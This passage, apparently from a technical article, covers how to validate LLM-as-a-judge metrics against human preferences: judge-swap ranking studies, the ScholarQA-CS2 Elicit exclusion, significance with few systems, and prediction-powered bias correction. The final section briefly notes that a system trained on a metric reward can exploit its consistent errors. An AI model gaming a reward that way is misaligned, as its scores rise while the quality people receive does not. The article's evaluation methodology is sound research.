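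*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Five models judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers from nine systems, seeing each pair in both orders. Each pair also had one user's vote. In the table, the reversed pairs are calculated from the published tau-b between the judge's ranking and the voters' ranking. The next column shows how much more often a judge favoured Anthropic's systems than voters did. The last column covers the 23 pairs of systems in which voters preferred one system by at least 10 points, and counts those for which up to 100 verdicts did not reliably reproduce that preference.

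| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau-b of rankings | System pairs reversed, of 36 | Lean towards Anthropic's systems | Unsettled, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | −11 points | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | −10 points | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | +7 points | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | +10 points | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | +25 points | 16 |

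The first two judges agreed only weakly with individual votes but ranked the systems almost as voters did. They needed 25 verdicts to settle 22 of the 23 pairs, while eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes. The other judges, Opus and Sonnet, are stronger models with only slightly lower kappas, but they reversed three times as many pairs. They ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh.

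Voters put Anthropic's three systems in the last three places, so a judge that exaggerates real differences will seem biased against them. That could explain the negative lean figures for Haiku and Flash-Lite, whose rankings stayed close to the voters'. Luna leaned toward Anthropic's systems, and its ranking differed greatly from the voters'. It ran with reasoning turned off, so its result may not apply to other settings. The voters were ordinary users, mostly not experts, so a judge that disagrees with them may still be identifying better answers.

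Repeating a comparison with a judge from another company catches some wrong conclusions, but not all. Luna's judgments led to 14 conclusions about which of two systems was better, and half of them contradicted the voters. Keeping only the conclusions that Haiku's judgments also supported left eight, seven of which matched the voters. But Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs in this test, including the one that both got wrong.

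Agreement between automatic rankings can't replace a comparison with human judgments. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.87 between two LLM judging pipelines' rankings of ten research agents. *DRBench Pro* reports that its ranking of 16 agents is stable when the metric's settings change. Both results suggest that the rankings are repeatable, but a metric with a consistent bias would pass both tests.

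### Elicit and the ScholarQA-CS2 ranking

The clearest example for long reports is the ScholarQA-CS2 study, in which Hwang and colleagues ranked six systems once by expert preference and once by the metric's average score.

| System | Experts' rank | Metric's rank | Tau if this system is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| ScholarQA-CS2-SFT | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
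| STORM | 4 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 | 0.20 |

The published system-level correlation is 0.40 with all six systems and 0.70 without Elicit. The ranks in the table give 0.47 and 0.80. A single pair of rankings without ties cannot produce either published value, so both are probably averages over parts of the data.

Hwang and colleagues suspect that reformatting the reports lowered Elicit's rank. If so, the labels are at fault and the higher correlation is closer to the truth. But the citation check suggests that Elicit's text was also confusing. Researchers in that check saw single claims, not the layout of whole reports, and leaving out Elicit's claims raised their agreement with the LLM judge on whether a claim was fully supported from 69% to 75%. If the metric gives high scores to text that experts can't follow, the metric is flawed and Elicit should be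 kept in the result. Showing experts Elicit's original reports for a new set of questions would help to decide between these explanations.

Removing a system after seeing the result is risky, even with a plausible explanation. The last column of the table averages 0.47, the same as the correlation for all six systems, so removing a system at random doesn't change the correlation on average. Removing the system with the largest disagreement, however, is bound to raise it. Hwang and colleagues report the correlation both with and without the removed system, which lets readers see the effect, but the 0.70 without it is not an estimate of how the metric will do on the next set of systems.

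Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, offer a safer rule from machine translation. They treat a system as an outlier only if its human score is unusually far from the median. Disagreement between the metric and people is not a reason to exclude a system, because it may reflect the metric's errors, which the test is meant to find. Excluding systems under this rule can lower the correlation as well as raise it. One metric's correlation with human scores for 22 English–German systems fell from 0.92 to −0.01 after they removed two outliers. The metric had correctly given a very bad system a low score but was useless for ranking the rest.

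### How little six systems can prove

The metric's ranking reverses four of the 15 pairs of systems in the experts' ranking. Six systems can be ordered in 720 ways, and 98 of these have four or fewer reversed pairs. A metric that ordered the systems at random would do at least this well 13.6% of the time.

| Systems | Possible orderings | Most reversed pairs with a chance below 5% | Lowest tau that qualifies |
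|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 120 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 720 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 9 | 0.50 |

Without Elicit, one of the remaining ten pairs is reversed. Only 5 of the 120 possible orderings of five systems (4.2%) do that well. That looks statistically significant, but it doesn't account for the choice of which system to remove. Of the 720 possible orderings of six systems, 102 (14.2%) have at most one reversed pair after removing whichever system helps most. That chance is slightly higher than it was before Elicit was removed.

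With nine systems, a random ordering would match or beat the six reversals by Opus and Sonnet only 0.6% of the time, but it would do at least as well as Luna 31% of the time. Beating a random ordering is also a low standard, since a word count might do it. The human ranking is uncertain too, particularly where two systems are close. A validation that aims to support rankings needs more systems as well as more questions.

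### Correcting a metric with a small human sample

Instead of trusting that a metric has no bias, researchers can measure the bias on a few labelled pairs and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced this method for scientific data in general. For a win rate, it needs three averages: the metric's win rate on many unlabelled pairs (M), its win rate on a random sample of labelled pairs (m), and the human win rate on that sample (h). The estimate is

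M + (h − m)

The term in brackets estimates the metric's bias, with the sign reversed. The result is unbiased however poor the metric is, but a poor metric adds noise. The plain version can then be less precise than the human labels alone, so *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight λ:

h + λ (M − m)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain version of the estimator, and setting λ = 0 ignores the metric. With n labelled and N unlabelled pairs, the λ that gives the most precise estimate is the covariance of the human and metric choices divided by the product of (1 + n/N) and the variance of the metric's choices.

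In an invented example, a metric compares systems P and Q on 2,000 unlabelled pairs of answers and rates P's answer higher in 62% of them. People label 200 other pairs from the same two systems.

| | Metric prefers P | Metric prefers Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer P | 90 | 14 | 104 |
| People prefer Q | 30 | 66 | 96 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

On the labelled pairs, people prefer P 52% of the time, and the metric scores P higher 60% of the time. The metric is 78% accurate, but most of its mistakes favour P. The plain estimate is 62% + (52% − 60%) = 54%. With the best weight, about 0.52, the estimate is 52% + 0.52 × (62% − 60%), or about 53%.

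| Method | Estimated win rate of P | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Metric alone | 62% | ±2.1 points |
| Human labels alone | 52% | ±6.9 points |
| Plain correction | 54% | ±6.7 points |
| Weighted correction | 53% | ±5.8 points |

The metric alone makes P a clear winner. After correction, the interval runs from 47% to 59%, so the data don't show which system people prefer. The narrow margin of error in the first row was misleading because it didn't account for the bias.

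The gain in precision is modest. It is as if people had labelled 281 pairs instead of 200. Arawjo, whose software package evalstats applies these corrections automatically, gives the formula for this effective number of labels:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² (1 − n/(N + n)))

Here ρ is the correlation between the metric's results and the human ones. In the simulations, useful gains began near ρ² = 0.4, where adding the metric was equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels. At ρ² = 0.6 the factor was about 2.3, and below 0.2 the metric helped little.

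Most metrics for long-form answers probably have a ρ² below 0.4. If the two systems win equally often and nobody declares a tie, ρ is 2a − 1, so ρ² = 0.4 requires an accuracy of about 82%. An accuracy of 74% gives ρ² = 0.23 and a factor of 1.3 at best. The formula for the agreement ceiling also implies that a metric can reach 0.4 against single labels only if two people agree on at least 70% of pairs.

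Accuracy can overstate how much an automatic judge adds to human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of human preferences between chatbot answers, but the reported correlation was 0.18. Using its judgments would help about as much as collecting 3% more human labels. Dorner and colleagues give a theoretical limit that matters for evaluating the newest systems. If the judge is no better at the task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can more than double the value of the human labels.

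For this correction, Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen labels for each condition, and insists that nobody tune the judge on those items, because the correction would then underestimate the judge's bias. The correction is necessary even when agreement is high. In one simulation with yes-or-no scores, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still led to false findings about 37% of the time.

Another of Arawjo's examples uses simulated data and a judge that gives longer feedback higher scores. A new prompt makes the feedback shorter and, by construction, 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale. The judge's scores show no difference between the old and new prompts. Correcting them with 15 human-scored items per prompt gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's scores had agreed closely with the human ones (an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1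 is perfect), so the judge would have passed a routine validation.

The human labels must also cover the systems being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction that works for one model may not work equally well for another. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, in continuously updated rankings, the win rate for a pair of models cannot be estimated with the usual precision if the chance of asking people about that pair falls towards zero, even with help from a fixed judge. A developer who adds a new system therefore needs some new human labels for it.

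### What each use requires

Ranking very different systems requires the least validation of the metric. A metric with 74% accuracy and no bias needs only about 130 questions to detect a true win rate of 75%, and a bias of 10 points would not change the winner. Evidence from a varied set of systems is enough to justify using the metric to discard clearly weak prototypes, provided there is no large disagreement like the one over Elicit.

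When two systems are close in quality, a small bias in the metric can exceed the real difference between them. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) looked only at pairs of systems whose automatic scores differed by the small amounts common in practice, and found that ROUGE's correlation with human judgments was near zero. A high correlation over a wide range of systems is therefore no evidence that a metric can compare two versions of one system. The developer needs human labels on those two versions, with the metric as a supplement. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 labels, or about 520 if adding the metric is as informative as having 1.5 times as many labels.

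When a metric picks which of two answers to show a user, its errors are not averaged over many pairs, and each one reaches a user. Hwang and colleagues found a tau-b of only 0.25 between their metric and the experts on single pairs, and they recommend using overall preferences only to validate comparisons of systems. But accuracy on pairs is the right measure for a metric that picks answers. Low accuracy is a reason not to let the metric choose, or to let it choose only when the gap between its two scores is large, if held-out pairs show that its choices are reliable at large gaps.

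A metric needs the strongest evidence when it is used as a training reward, because the system can learn to exploit any consistent error. Mathur and colleagues doubted that translation metrics were suitable for tuning strong systems. Accuracy on existing pairs is weaker evidence for this use than for others, because training produces new kinds of answers that the validation did not include. Developers should have people compare answers from before and after training, and stop using the reward if its score keeps rising while the human win rate does not.
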